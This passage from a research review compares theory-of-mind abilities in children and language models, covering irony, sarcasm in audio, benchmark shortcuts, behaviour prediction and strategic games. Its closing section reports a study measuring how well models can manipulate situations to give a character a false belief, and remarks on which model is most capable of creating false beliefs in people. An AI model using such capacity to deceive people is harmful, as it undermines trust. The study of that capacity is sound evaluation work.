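| The lake is frozen solid, and she is spreading a beach towel on the ice to make Tom laugh | No | No | No | Joke |

Children seem to learn these distinctions gradually. According to Mazzarella and Pouscoulous, they first take ironic remarks for mistakes, then for lies, and only later recognise them as irony. In a 1984 study they cite, even nine-year-olds tended to mistake irony for lying, and children didn't reliably tell the two apart until age thirteen.

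Other studies give much lower ages. *Irony and Perspective-Taking in Children* puts the usual lower limit at about six, with some signs of understanding at three or four, and attributes the differences to the materials and measures. In one experiment Airenti describes, for example, a character says "Your mommy will be happy!" to someone who has just broken a plate. Children only had to recognise that the mother would be upset, and some three-year-olds did. But a child who knows that mothers dislike broken plates can give that answer without considering what the speaker meant.

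### The link with second-order belief

Ellen Winner and Sue Leekam argued in 1991 that telling irony from a white lie requires a second-order judgement about whether the speaker wants the other person to know the truth. *Pragmatics as Metacognitive Control* cites their study as evidence that children have difficulty with irony until second-order theory of mind matures, at around seven.

Two years later, Francesca Happé made the more detailed prediction that similes require no theory of mind, metaphors require first-order theory of mind, and irony requires second-order theory of mind. In *Communicative competence and theory of mind in autism*, she tested this in three experiments with autistic and non-autistic young people. The results largely fitted the prediction, but Mazzarella and Noveck (2021) point out in *Pragmatics and mind reading* that the fit was not complete.

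Eva Filippova and Janet Astington found further support in 2008, when they tested children aged five, seven and nine. Those who passed a second-order false-belief task tended to understand irony better, even after the researchers controlled for age, memory, vocabulary and sensitivity to tone of voice.

Bosco and Gabbatore (2017), in *Sincere, Deceitful, and Ironic Communicative Acts*, tested 120 Italian children in four groups of 30, aged from three and a half to eight and a half. The children watched short videos of two people communicating in words or gestures, and either explained what someone meant or supplied a suitable remark themselves. They found irony harder than deceit, and deceit harder than sincere communication. First-order theory of mind helped to explain their scores on sincere and deceitful acts, but not on irony. Second-order theory of mind had no specific role in any of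 the three.

This is weaker evidence against a link than it looks. Half the children were five and a half or younger, an age at which many fail second-order tests, and the second-order score came from only two stories. If most of the younger children scored near zero, their scores could hardly predict which of them understood irony better. The study also combined understanding irony with producing it.

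Even a firm correlation would need explaining. Winner and Leekam's argument concerns telling irony from lies, both of which are false statements. But metaphors are usually false too, and in Happé's study understanding them correlated with first-order theory of mind. Happé explained that an ironic speaker expresses a thought about somebody else's thought, as in the echo account, while a metaphor is about the world. Wilson suggested in 2009 that understanding irony and passing the ice-cream story both require judging whether a thought is true. In the story, a child has to see that John is wrong about what Mary thinks, and with irony, a listener has to see that the speaker considers the echoed thought wrong.

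What irony logically involves also differs from what goes on in a listener's head. Nakassis and Snedeker (2002) warn against treating the logical analysis as a theory of comprehension, since adults sometimes understand ironic remarks as quickly as literal ones. The evidence supports a connection between irony and second-order belief in school-age children, but it doesn't show that every ironic remark requires second-order reasoning.

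### Written irony and the strange stories

In Strachan and colleagues' irony test, each session included either the ironic or the literal version of every story. GPT-4 did slightly better than people, while GPT-3.5 and LLaMA2-70B did clearly worse.

The two weaker models failed in different ways. GPT-3.5 was right about every literal remark but missed some of the ironic ones, so it was biased towards literal readings. It made more of its errors early in a session, perhaps because the repeated question about whether the speaker believed the remark gave it a clue. LLaMA2-70B made errors on both kinds of remark, which suggests it had trouble telling them apart.

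The test's only question is whether the speaker believed the remark, which is the first of the three things a listener has to infer. "No" is the right answer for a lie as well as for irony, and a respondent can give that answer just by noticing that the remark doesn't match the facts.

Happé's strange stories, published in 1994, test more because the test-taker has to give an explanation. On Strachan and colleagues' set of these stories, GPT-4 scored higher than people, GPT-3.5 scored about the same and LLaMA2-70B scored lower. None of the models did reliably worse on the new stories than on the published ones.

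*Does ChatGPT have a typical or atypical theory of mind?* (Attanasio, Mazza and colleagues, 2024) used an Italian version with 13 stories, including jokes, lies, white lies, irony and sarcasm. ChatGPT-4 got all 13 right and ChatGPT-3.5 got 11, compared with averages of 11.5 for 54 typical adults and 9.5 for 51 autistic people. Each model took the test only once, in early 2024.

ChatGPT-3.5 passed the irony and sarcasm stories. Its two errors were on other stories. In one, a woman says she will have to drown her kittens if nobody takes one. The model identified this as persuasion but did not answer whether it was true, and instead recommended animal shelters and neutering. In the other, Simon, a known liar, tells Max that a racket is under the bed. Max should look in the closet, because he expects Simon to lie, but ChatGPT-3.5 answered that he might check under the bed anyway.

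The marking was lenient in that an explanation could earn the point by referring to physical facts instead of anyone's thoughts or feelings. A perfect score therefore doesn't require a mental-state explanation for every story.

In 2023 Jennifer Hu and colleagues compared people and models on several kinds of implied meaning, including irony, lies, metaphor and indirect requests. The largest models did well, and when they were wrong they tended to choose the literal meaning, as people did. These models had more trouble when the meaning depended on someone violating a social expectation.

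Smaller models do especially poorly on irony. *Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs* (2025) reports results for small open models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. The table gives the range of results across three of these models, with a simple prompt and with a prompt based on Grice's theory of how listeners work out what a speaker means.

| Kind of meaning | Simple prompt | Prompt based on Grice |
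|---|---|---|
| Irony | 40–55% | 55–73% |
| Deceit | 77–82% | 66–76% |
| Indirect speech | 78–80% | 76–90% |

With the longer prompt, all three models did better on irony but worse on deceit. Some of the improvement on irony may therefore come from a greater tendency to infer hidden meanings, rather than a better ability to tell when a speaker wants to be believed.

These results on written irony all come from models released in 2024 or earlier. GPT-4 already did better than people in 2023, so plain ironic stories are unlikely to reveal differences between the leading models of 2026.

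### When tone carries the cue

In speech, the same sentence can be sincere or sarcastic depending on how someone says it. Models that accept audio can in principle use pitch, loudness and timing, but they may rely only on the words.

*CLASH* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) separated words from tone by altering recordings of English and Mandarin conversations. One version kept the words clear but flattened the pitch and loudness. Another kept the pitch but made the words hard to understand, and a third combined both changes. All three were given to Qwen3-Omni, an open model that takes audio. The scores below are the probability that the model rates a random sarcastic line as more sarcastic than a random sincere one, so guessing gives 0.5.

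| Version of the recording | English | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| Clear words, flattened tone | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Blurred words, natural pitch | 0.37 | 0.55 |
| Blurred words, flattened tone | 0.34 | 0.47 |

The model relied much more on the words than on the tone. When it couldn't make out the words, it answered that every line was sincere. The English scores below 0.5 are partly due to length, because sarcastic lines in that collection are longer on average and the model gave longer unintelligible clips lower ratings. Adjusting for length reduced the advantage of words over tone in English from 0.30 to 0.14.

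Tone does contain useful information. Singh, Sood and colleagues (2026), in *ProSarc*, built a system that detects sarcasm from audio alone by looking for changes in delivery that clash with the overall emotion of a remark. Its F1 score was 75.3 out of 100 on English sitcom clips and 62.9 on spontaneous podcast speech. F1 combines how much of the sarcasm the system finds with how often the remarks it flags are sarcastic. The sitcom result may overstate how clearly people signal sarcasm in everyday conversation, because actors exaggerate.

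*When Models Hear What They Expect* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) examines how models use tone when they also have a transcript, with material from English sitcoms and Mandarin stand-up comedy. Adding the audio made Qwen3-Omni catch more sarcasm but also mistake more non-sarcastic lines for sarcasm.

| Change after adding audio, as a share of all clips | English | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| Sincere remarks wrongly called sarcastic | +9.8 points | +8.6 points |
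| Sarcastic remarks missed | −7.5 points | −9.7 points |

Total errors rose by 2.3 points in English and fell by 1.1 in Mandarin. The audio mostly changed the model's response bias, making it readier to answer "sarcastic". (The paper's abstract says that audio did not improve the detection of real sarcasm, which doesn't fit the drop in missed remarks.)

The sincere remarks that the model mistook for sarcasm tended to have higher pitch and more frequent or irregular pauses than those it judged correctly. Real sarcasm in the sitcoms was louder and lower in pitch. In the Mandarin clips, it had more total pause time and more rises and falls in pitch.

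Chen and colleagues tested whether pitch and pauses caused the errors by raising the pitch by 8.8 per cent and lengthening the pauses in sincere remarks that the models had classified correctly. Qwen3-Omni and the older Qwen2.5-Omni then classified 34 to 61 per cent of the English remarks and 19 to 41 per cent of the Mandarin ones as sarcastic. Gemini 3 Flash Preview made this error less often, in 5 to 17 per cent of cases.

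This is good evidence that pitch and pauses influence the models' answers. But the changed answers may not all be mistakes, since earlier research found that English listeners also rate speech as more sarcastic when it is longer and its pitch is altered. Human ratings of the altered clips would show how often people agree with the models.

### Shortcuts and controls

The simplest shortcut in written tests is to treat exaggerated praise after a bad event as irony. A model can also rely on stock phrases such as "Oh, that's just great", which people often use ironically. The conversation before a remark can also be enough to identify irony. When Sun and colleagues gave Qwen3-Omni the text of the preceding Mandarin dialogue, it scored 0.67 even with the remark's words blurred and its tone flattened.

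We can turn the four lake situations into an item family by adding a sincere version, in which the water really is warm. Every version uses the same wording, so the phrase can't give away the answer. The table shows how three rules do on the question of whether Nina is being ironic.

| Version | Irony if the words don't fit the facts | Irony if she doesn't believe it | Irony if she neither believes it nor wants to be believed |
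|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere | Right | Right | Right |
| Mistake | Wrong | Right | Right |
| Lie | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
| Joke | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Irony | Right | Right | Right |

A test with only sincere and ironic versions, like the one Strachan and colleagues used, can't distinguish between these rules. Adding matched lies would identify respondents who consider what the speaker believes but not what she wants the listener to believe. Only the joke requires respondents to consider her attitude, but researchers would need to check that people agree it is a joke, because joking and irony are hard to separate.

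Ironic praise works against the first shortcut in a different way, because the event is good and the words are negative. For example, if Tom insists that he can't cook and then serves an excellent dinner, Nina might say, "You're right, this is awful." Hancock, Dunham and Purdy found that five- and six-year-olds were not equally good at detecting ironic criticism and ironic praise, so a test should score the two separately. They also found that noticing that a remark isn't literal and working out what the speaker intends are separable skills.

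For this reason, a test should include questions beyond whether a remark is ironic. For the lake story, these could be whether Nina thinks the water is warm, whether she wants Tom to think so, and what she thinks of his promise. *The Development of Mandarin-Speaking Children’s Comprehension of Irony* describes children who correctly judged that a speaker was dissatisfied and critical, but gave explanations that didn't fit that judgement or didn't show how the remark conveyed criticism. Some explained ironic remarks as attempts to avoid direct criticism, as if they were white lies.

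For speech, the equivalent control is to keep the words fixed and vary the delivery. *What Makes Synthetic Speech Sound Sarcastic?* (2026) did this with computer-generated voices. In that study, 66 English speakers and Qwen3-Omni rated the same utterances for sarcasm from 1 to 5. Researchers could also play each recording after each of the lake stories, which would show whether a model takes both the situation and the voice into account.

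## How scores on the six capacities compare

The scores given so far come from different models, prompts and marking rules. GPT-4 explained most hints in 2023 and o3 misjudged most rotated views in 2025, but that doesn't show that hints are easier than viewpoints. A fairer comparison uses tests from a single study, given to the same models with the same instructions. Even then, a low score can mean that a capacity is weak or that its questions are harder.

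### CogToM and the reversed order of difficulty

The broadest comparison of this kind is CogToM, with 46 tasks and 8,513 multiple-choice questions. Tong and colleagues gave it to 22 models dating from July 2023 to late 2025. Early models such as Llama-2 scored 45 to 55 per cent overall, while Qwen3-Max and GPT-5.1 scored above 80 per cent.

Scores varied widely by type of task. Most scores on emotions, desires and non-literal language (which includes sarcasm, lies and faux pas) were between 80 and 95 per cent. The median score on perception tasks, which are about what someone sees from another position, was about 20 per cent.

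For some models, the order of difficulty also seemed to be the reverse of children's. GPT-5.1 scored 96 per cent on stories about hidden emotions but 62 per cent on the See-Know Task, which asks who knows something because they have seen it. On Wellman and Liu's scale, children pass a similar test of knowledge well before the hidden-emotion test. The older Qwen-7B-Chat scored 71 per cent on hidden emotions but 5 per cent on a task that toddlers can manage. In that task, the model is told that it loves cookies and hates broccoli, but that Ayaka has just shown she likes only the broccoli, and it has to choose which food to hand her.

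Tong and colleagues relate this to Moravec's paradox, the observation that abstract reasoning can be easy for machines while the basic perceptual skills of small children are hard. They suggest that models learn to talk about feelings from patterns in text, without the grounding in perception that children have.

### Is the reversal real?

The perception scores don't show a reversal, because the harder of the two perception tasks is also hard for children. In that task, four objects stand at the corners of a table, and the model has to work out how the arrangement looks to someone on another side. The task is closer to Piaget's three mountains than to the turtle drawing.

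In the sample item, the four options are the views from the four sides of the table. The questions are about the other three sides, so the model's own view is always wrong. Random guessing would score 25 per cent, so a median near 20 suggests that many models tended to choose a particular wrong option, probably their own view. The median covers all 22 models, many of them old or small, so it is weak evidence of how GPT-5.1 performs.

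The other perception task is harder than the test it replaces, which uses a card with a different picture on each side. The new task uses a die with pictures numbered from 1 to 6, where opposite faces add up to 7. If you see the sun (1), the person opposite sees the snowflake (6). The model has to turn a picture into a number, subtract it from 7 and turn the result back into a picture. People around a table would also see the top of the die, so the question has one answer only if everyone sees a single face.

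The four-object task has a further problem. GPT-5.1 couldn't write usable new scenes for it, so the researchers took five existing scenes and had a script replace the nouns. If each scene has three questions, as the sample does, the 300 questions are really 15 puzzles with different objects. The standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in a score s based on n independent questions, is:

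standard error = √(s × (1 − s) / n)

The standard error of a 20 per cent score is about 2 percentage points with 300 questions but about 10 with 15. If a model's answers don't depend on the nouns, the larger figure is the right one.

The prompt told models to give only a letter, without any reasoning, which may also have lowered scores on some tasks more than on others. This restriction should matter little for a question about someone's mood but a lot for one that takes several steps. *ToMBench* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested ten models from 2023 with and without step-by-step reasoning. In English, reasoning left the overall average almost unchanged (54.4 and 54.6 per cent) but raised the average on questions about what characters know from 34 to 41 per cent. GPT-5.5 also did far better on the Director Task in the study that let it reason, though the two studies differed in other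 ways.

GPT-5.1 may have had an advantage on the emotion stories because it helped to write them. The researchers used it to expand 44 of the 46 tasks and to supply the answers. They revised or dropped questions when human annotators disagreed with an answer. On the hidden-emotion questions, two annotators gave the same answer 86 per cent of the time before these corrections, yet GPT-5.1 scored 96 per cent on the final version. The advantage can't be very large overall, since Qwen3-235B did about as well although it wrote none of the items. It also can't explain the low See-Know score, because GPT-5.1 helped to write those items too.

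The See-Know items themselves are a more likely reason. The children in Wellman and Liu's study had to consider one person who hadn't looked in one box, while the sample item in CogToM has six people, including the reader. Kazuha shows the others a picture of a maple tree and says there is treasure under it, but one person is asleep. Another then leaves, a newcomer arrives, and Kazuha shows a second picture, of a cherry tree. The model has to say who would dig under each tree. By contrast, in the sample hidden-emotion story, a boy "squeezed out a smile" while his classmates laughed at his mistakes, and the forced smile makes the answer obvious.

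Part of the weakness is probably real, though. When Bawatneh and colleagues had models list the facts of a story and every character's beliefs, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 78 per cent on the facts, 53 per cent on first-order beliefs and 55 per cent on higher-order beliefs. The models could write at length, so a ban on reasoning can't explain the difference. GPT-5.1 may well be worse at tracking who knows what than at naming a hidden feeling, but the 34-point gap in CogToM exaggerates the difference.

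### Comparing models with people

A human baseline for every task helps to show whether a low score reflects a weak capacity or hard questions. EPITOME, the battery of six experiments by Jones and colleagues, includes these baselines. It tested text-davinci-002, a GPT-3 model from before ChatGPT, so the scores are out of date, but they illustrate how much a baseline can change how we interpret them.

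| Experiment | Model | People |
|---|---|---|
| Strange stories | 83% | 86% |
| False belief | 74% | 83% |
| Mental states nested up to seven deep | 73% | 85% |
| Characters' thoughts and feelings in a Hemingway story | 62% | 46% |
| Indirect requests | 50% | 62% |
| What "some" implies, given what the speaker has checked | 25% | 56% |
| The same test with exact numbers | 45% | 72% |

The model scored 62 per cent on questions about the characters' minds in the Hemingway story, while people averaged 46. Some of its lead came from reading comprehension. The model answered every comprehension question correctly, and people who did the same averaged 57 per cent on the characters' minds. On the nested stories, the model dropped to chance on questions about mental states beyond five levels, but not on control questions about equally long chains of other relationships.

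The human baselines also have weaknesses. For the false-belief test, the researchers excluded 513 of the 1,156 participants because they wrongly answered a question about where the object was. This removed people who weren't paying attention, but it also raised the human score, and the model didn't have to pass the same check.

ToMBench has eight tasks. The 20 graduate students who provided its baseline averaged 85.4 per cent, and the best model of 2023, a version of GPT-4, averaged 75.3 per cent. Bawatneh and colleagues later gave newer models the original questions for seven of the tasks. The table compares two of these models, both from 2025, with the students. The students took the test in Chinese and the models in English, so small differences between their scores mean little.

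| Type of story | People | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemma-3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hints | 97% | 99% | 51% |
| Ambiguous glances and gestures | 95% | 84% | 59% |
| Strange stories | 89% | 88% | 60% |
| False belief | 87% | 91% | 60% |
| Faux pas | 80% | 77% | 67% |
| What "some" or "almost half" implies | 76% | 63% | 35% |
| Persuasion | 70% | 65% | 45% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro scores much lower on faux pas than on hints, but people show nearly the same gap, so the faux pas questions may just be less clear. Overall, the tasks rank similarly in difficulty for the model and for people (a rank correlation of 0.82). Gemini falls furthest below people on questions about what "some" implies, which also require arithmetic, and on questions about ambiguous gestures.

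Gemma's order is different, and it scores highest on faux pas. Chen and colleagues noticed that the 2023 models also did well on faux pas, partly because many of those questions have only two possible answers. After the same correction for guessing as for FlipSet, 75 per cent on yes-or-no questions is equivalent to 62.5 per cent on questions with four options.

Chen and colleagues also tried a stricter rule that counts a story as passed only if every answer about it is correct. This widened the gap between people and the best model from 10.1 to 16.2 points. The stricter rule helps detect lucky guesses, but it makes capacities harder to compare because ToMBench has six questions per false-belief story, four per faux pas story and usually one per hint. If a model has a 90 per cent chance of getting each question right, independently of the others, it will pass about 53 per cent of the false-belief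 stories, 66 per cent of the faux pas stories and 90 per cent of the hints, even though it is no worse at one capacity than another.

On one set of ToMBench questions, people were right 93.3 per cent of the time and two versions of GPT-4 only 26.7 and 3.3 per cent. In the scenario, a robot on a space station has never come across plants, but it sways and bends like flowers in the wind, and the task is to say what it might be imitating. Any answer involving flowers is wrong, because the robot can't imitate something it doesn't know about. As with the four objects on the table, one wrong option closely matches the description, so a model that picks the best match will score below chance.

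Even the ranking of models can depend on the test format. Among the nine models that took both of Bawatneh and colleagues' tests, Gemma-3 27B ranked second at listing characters' beliefs and last on the multiple-choice questions.

### Intentions and viewpoints in pictures

The contrast was even sharper in tests that used pictures. *Vision Language Models See What You Want but not What You See* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested 37 vision-language models on two benchmarks. IntentBench asks about people's intentions in 100 pictures of ambiguous social situations. PerspectBench adapts the three mountains task into 241 items that show a doll looking at a group of cans from different angles.

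All 37 models scored above chance (25 per cent) on intentions, and GPT-4o came close to the human score. None scored above chance (29 per cent) on viewpoints. Larger models did better on intentions but not on viewpoints. The correlation between scores on the two tests was 0.03.

Gao and colleagues suggest that a model can infer intentions from general knowledge of how people behave, but needs an internal representation of the scene to work out a viewpoint. This is plausible, and the models' poor results on viewpoints fit those of other studies from the same period. But the near-zero correlation is weak evidence that the two abilities are independent. If no model can take the doll's viewpoint, their scores on that task differ because some pick their own view more often than others.

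The pictures also differ in ways unrelated to theory of mind. IntentBench uses everyday scenes like those models may often have seen in training, while PerspectBench uses bare laboratory arrangements. A better comparison would use the same pictures for both kinds of question, much as Góral and colleagues did with their LEGO scenes.

The contrast doesn't reverse the order in which children develop these capacities either. Meltzoff found that 18-month-olds could infer what an adult was trying to do, more than two years before children pass the turtle test. Gao and colleagues write that children understand intentions much later than viewpoints, which may be true of complicated social situations.

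### The six capacities side by side

The perspective-taking result in the table comes from Guo and colleagues' Director Task, and the second-order result from Slater and colleagues' test of producing beliefs. The other four results come from Bawatneh and colleagues.

| Capacity | Classic test | Age in children | Shortcut that passes it | Control that excludes it | Latest model result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
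| Perspective-taking | Two-sided card (level 1), turtle drawing (level 2) | About 3 for level 1, 4 to 5 for level 2 | Give the opposite of your own view | Barriers and many viewing angles | GPT-6 Sol: 91% on level 1 |
| False belief | Sally–Anne | 4 to 5 | Name the first hiding place | True-belief controls and altered stories | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 91%, including some second-order questions |
| Second-order belief | Ice-cream van | 6 to 7 | Name the original place | Versions that vary what one character thinks the other saw | GPT-5: about 80%, including first-order goals |
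| Intent inference | Failed actions, hinting task | 18 months for failed actions | Treat every remark as a request | The same remark from a speaker who knows the request is impossible | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 99% on hints |
| Faux pas | Faux pas stories | 9 to 11 | Assume the speaker didn't know | Versions in which the speaker did know | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 77% |
| Irony | Ironic remarks, strange stories | About 6, though many confuse it with lying for years | Check whether the words fit the facts | The same words as a lie, a mistake or a joke | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 88% on strange stories, which also include lies and jokes |

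Most of the classic tests share the weakness that their right answers are predictable. For example, Sally is always mistaken, the speaker is always hinting, and Lisa never knew about the curtains. The controls change what somebody saw, knows or wants and keep the rest of the item as similar as possible. All six capacities can also require working out who had access to which information, so a model that is bad at this may fail any of the tests.

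The right answer is more clear-cut for some capacities than for others. Geometry determines what someone can see, and the tracking rule determines what a character believes in a simple story. For hints, faux pas and irony, the right answer is whatever most people agree on, so a model's score means little without a human score to compare it with.

The typical errors also differ by capacity and include egocentric answers about viewpoints, excessive caution about faux pas, and literal readings of irony. The perspective-taking score, which is for level 1, comes from a model released in 2026, while the other five come from models released in 2025.

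## Whether correct answers carry over to a model's own choices

A model can give the same answers as people without working them out in the same way. Hu and colleagues illustrate this with a story in which Anne leaves a fork in the kitchen and Sally moves it to the bedroom while Anne is away. A model that tracks what Anne saw will answer that Anne will look in the kitchen, but so will a model that has only learned that forks are usually kept in kitchens. Both could score 100 per cent on such stories, though only the first would be working out the answer in anything like the way people do.

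Researchers can look inside a model to see which it is doing, as Sahin and colleagues did with Qwen. They can also check whether the model can use what it seems to know. A person who realises that Anne doesn't know about the move can predict what she will do, judge her fairly for it, and keep the fork hidden from her. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) uses the term "knowing-doing gap" for cases where a model's predictions about others don't guide its actions.

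### Predicting and judging what a character does

*SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 1,147 two-sentence stories. In one, a can of Pringles contains mouldy chips, and Mary picks up the can in the supermarket and walks to the cashier. The first question is whether Mary probably knows about the mould. The second is whether she will pay for the can or report the mould. For the third, the model is told that she paid and must judge whether that was reasonable. Each question has two possible answers, so random guessing would average 50 per cent.

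The updated results cover 21 models, the newest of which is GPT-5, from 2025. Here are six of them.

| Model | Is she aware? | What will she do? | Was it reasonable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 91.8% | 22.1% | 49.3% |

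The first column probably overstates some models' ability to judge what a character knows. The character is unaware in every story, so a model that always answers "no" would score 100 per cent. Llama-3.2-1B, one of the smallest models tested, scored 91.8 per cent, while the larger Llama-3.2-3B scored 62.1. The smaller model's higher score seems more likely to come from a bias towards answering "no" than from better inferences about what shoppers know.

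The low scores in the last column suggest a consistent error, because guessing would have earned 50 per cent. GPT-4o usually judged the characters as if they knew what the reader knows. It made the same mistake when Gu and colleagues told it to think step by step. In one story, a neighbour sees Emily carrying a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside. GPT-4o reasoned that the neighbour would put safety first and call animal control, without considering that the neighbour couldn't know about the snake.

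Reminding the models of their own answer to the first question helped much more. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score rose from 67.0 to 96.9 per cent on predicting behaviour and from 24.9 to 84.1 per cent on judging it. So Claude could work out what follows from Mary's ignorance, but often failed to take her ignorance into account unless reminded. The reminder helped GPT-4o less, and its judgement score reached only 42.2 per cent.

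A model's choice can also fail to match its earlier correct answer because of how it interprets the second question. This seems to have happened in the Director Task when researchers first asked what the director could see.

### Whether the answers come from a single theory

Some researchers use "theory of mind" more strictly, to mean a general model of how mental states cause actions. Someone with such a model can both predict an action from a belief and infer a belief from an action. *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (Muchovej, Royka and colleagues, 2026) tested whether GPT-4o has such a model, using answers collected in November 2024.

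In the first scenario, Jason stands next to a closed box, with a covered basket about 50 steps away. Each contains apples, oranges or both. The prompt gives the contents of each container, Jason's beliefs about them and the fruit he likes, and GPT-4o predicts which container he will open. Jason should walk to the basket only if he thinks the box holds nothing but fruit he dislikes. Across all 243 combinations, GPT-4o's predictions agreed better with this rule than with simpler ones, such as always choosing the nearer container.

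Muchovej and colleagues then replaced the containers with two film screenings, one starting in 5 minutes and the other in 90, and the fruit with film genres. If GPT-4o had a general model of how people act, its predictions for the two scenarios should have matched almost perfectly, but they correlated at only 0.48. When GPT-4o inferred beliefs and desires from actions, its inferences about beliefs correlated at 0.78 across the scenarios, but those about desires at only 0.18.

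The two scenarios aren't quite equivalent, though. Jason can take just an apple from a box that holds both fruits, but he can't watch only the romance in an action romance. Waiting 85 minutes is also a different kind of inconvenience from walking 50 steps. People's predictions might differ between the scenarios too, but the study has no human scores to show whether they do.

The last test avoids this problem because it checks each scenario separately. Suppose GPT-4o infers from Jason crossing the room that he thinks the box holds only oranges, which he dislikes. Given that belief and dislike, it should predict that he will cross the room. In both scenarios, GPT-4o's inferences didn't reliably lead it to predict the actions they were meant to explain. This is better evidence that it lacked a single model of minds, but it concerns only one language model from 2024.

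### Predicting a partner and playing against one

The tests so far are about other people's choices, but Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, gave models choices of their own. They distinguish literal theory of mind (predicting what others will do) from functional theory of mind (adapting one's own behaviour to others).

Their simplest test is 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against a partner who always makes the same move. A win earns one point, a tie earns nothing and a loss costs a point. In each round, the researchers recorded the model's own move and its prediction of the partner's move. They report how far each player fell short of the best possible result, and the table converts this shortfall into points out of 100.

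| Player | Partner's moves predicted | Points earned | Points if it had acted on its predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 70B | 97% | 3 | 95 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 97% | 46 | 95 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 64% | 93 | 46 |
| Simple learning program | 97% | 92 | 96 |

LLaMA-2 predicted "rock" almost every time, yet earned about as much as random play would have. The DeepSeek model, which reasons before answering, was much better at playing than at predicting. But in rock-paper-scissors against a partner that reacted to its moves, it did little better than random play.

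These results show that a prediction score can be a poor guide to how a model will act. They are weaker evidence about theory of mind, because predicting another "rock" after a long run of them only requires continuing a pattern. Riemer and colleagues also tested Llama-3 70B after telling it the partner's next move. It still earned only about 76 points, so at least part of its difficulty was in choosing the move that beats a known move.

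### Opponents who reason about the player

A partner who always plays rock has no expectations about the other player. Sohail and colleagues used opponents that do take the other player into account. Their rock-paper-scissors opponents were computer programs set to reason at one of three levels. Suppose both players have mostly chosen rock so far:

| Opponent's level | What the program assumes | What it plays | What beats it |
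|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing about the other player, so it follows its own habit | Rock | Paper |
| 1 | The other player will follow their habit and play rock | Paper | Scissors |
| 2 | The other player will try to beat its habit by playing paper | Scissors | Rock |

To win, a player has to reason exactly one level above the opponent. A player that always reasoned as deeply as possible would play rock in this round, which beats only the level-2 opponent. The player therefore has to work out from earlier rounds what kind of opponent it is facing.

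The other game has an employee, who works or shirks, and an employer, who inspects or doesn't. The participant always plays the employee, and earns points by working when the employer inspects or shirking when it doesn't. The employer is a program that responds to the employee's past choices and accounts for how its own choices affect what the employee expects. The game lasts 150 rounds.

Sohail and colleagues tested 67 people on the inspection game and 184 on rock-paper-scissors. They collected the 2,099 model runs between August and October 2025. In some runs, they told the model to predict the opponent's move first. GPT-5 didn't get this instruction because it already reasons before answering. These are the results for the inspection game:

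| Player | Rounds in which it worked | Share of maximum payoff | Share when told to predict first |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 34% | 55% | – |
| GPT-5 | 34% | 53% | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 5% | 37% | 56% |
| DeepSeek | 1% | 36% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | – | 28% | 45% |

GPT-5 did about as well as people. The three other models did worse than tossing a coin, which would earn half the maximum on average. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek shirked in nearly every round, a pattern that an employer can easily exploit.

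Predicting the employer's choices before making their own helped all three models, but only GPT-4.1 did as well as people, and only GPT-4.1 predicted those choices better than chance. DeepSeek's predictions were no better than chance, and Gemini's were worse than chance. DeepSeek therefore seems to have improved because it stopped shirking all the time, rather than because it understood the employer.

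To find out how the players were reasoning, the researchers fitted mathematical models to their choices. The one that best matched both people and GPT-5 updates P, the player's estimate of the probability that the employer won't inspect:

new P = old P + η × (N − old P) + κ × (W − expected W)

N is 1 if the employer didn't inspect in the last round and 0 if they did. W is 1 if the player worked and 0 if they shirked, and "expected W" is the player's estimate of how likely the employer thought the player was to work. Through the η term, the player learns from what the employer did. The κ term represents a second-order belief, because it allows for the employer becoming more trusting after the player works unexpectedly.

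This model closely reproduced how often people worked, how often they changed their choice and how much they earned. It also correctly predicted how often GPT-5 worked and how much GPT-5 earned, but it predicted that GPT-5 would change its choice in 43 per cent of rounds, and GPT-5 did so in 53 per cent. GPT-5 may have been using a different method that gave similar results.

In rock-paper-scissors, GPT-5 scored higher than people against all three opponents. As the opponents became more sophisticated, people's scores fell slightly, while GPT-5's rose slightly. DeepSeek scored lower than people overall. Predicting the opponent's move before choosing its own didn't raise DeepSeek's average score, but its score then fell less against the more sophisticated opponents.

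GPT-5 had some advantages over the human players. Its prompt listed the last ten rounds, which people had to remember, and it had no time limit. Its opponents also followed fixed rules, so a player good at finding patterns could beat them without thinking of them as having beliefs.

### Giving someone else a belief

Slater and colleagues asked models to move objects and people around so that a character ends up with a particular belief. For each task, they also wrote a story in which the character already holds that belief, and asked the model who believed what. The model's answers can then be compared directly with its actions. The table covers the 440 tasks that involved a false belief.

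| Model | Answered every question correctly | Produced the beliefs | Produced them after correct answers | Produced them after a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 77% | 80% | 82% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 48% | 52% | 31% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 81% | 36% | 38% | 31% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 34% | 36% | 23% |

In the last two columns, "after" refers to the matching question task, which the models took separately. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best on the questions and worst at producing beliefs, while GPT-5 did the opposite. Even within one model, correct answers only modestly predicted success on the matching belief-production task. Anyone who used question scores to identify which of these four models was most capable of giving people false beliefs would have chosen the wrong one.

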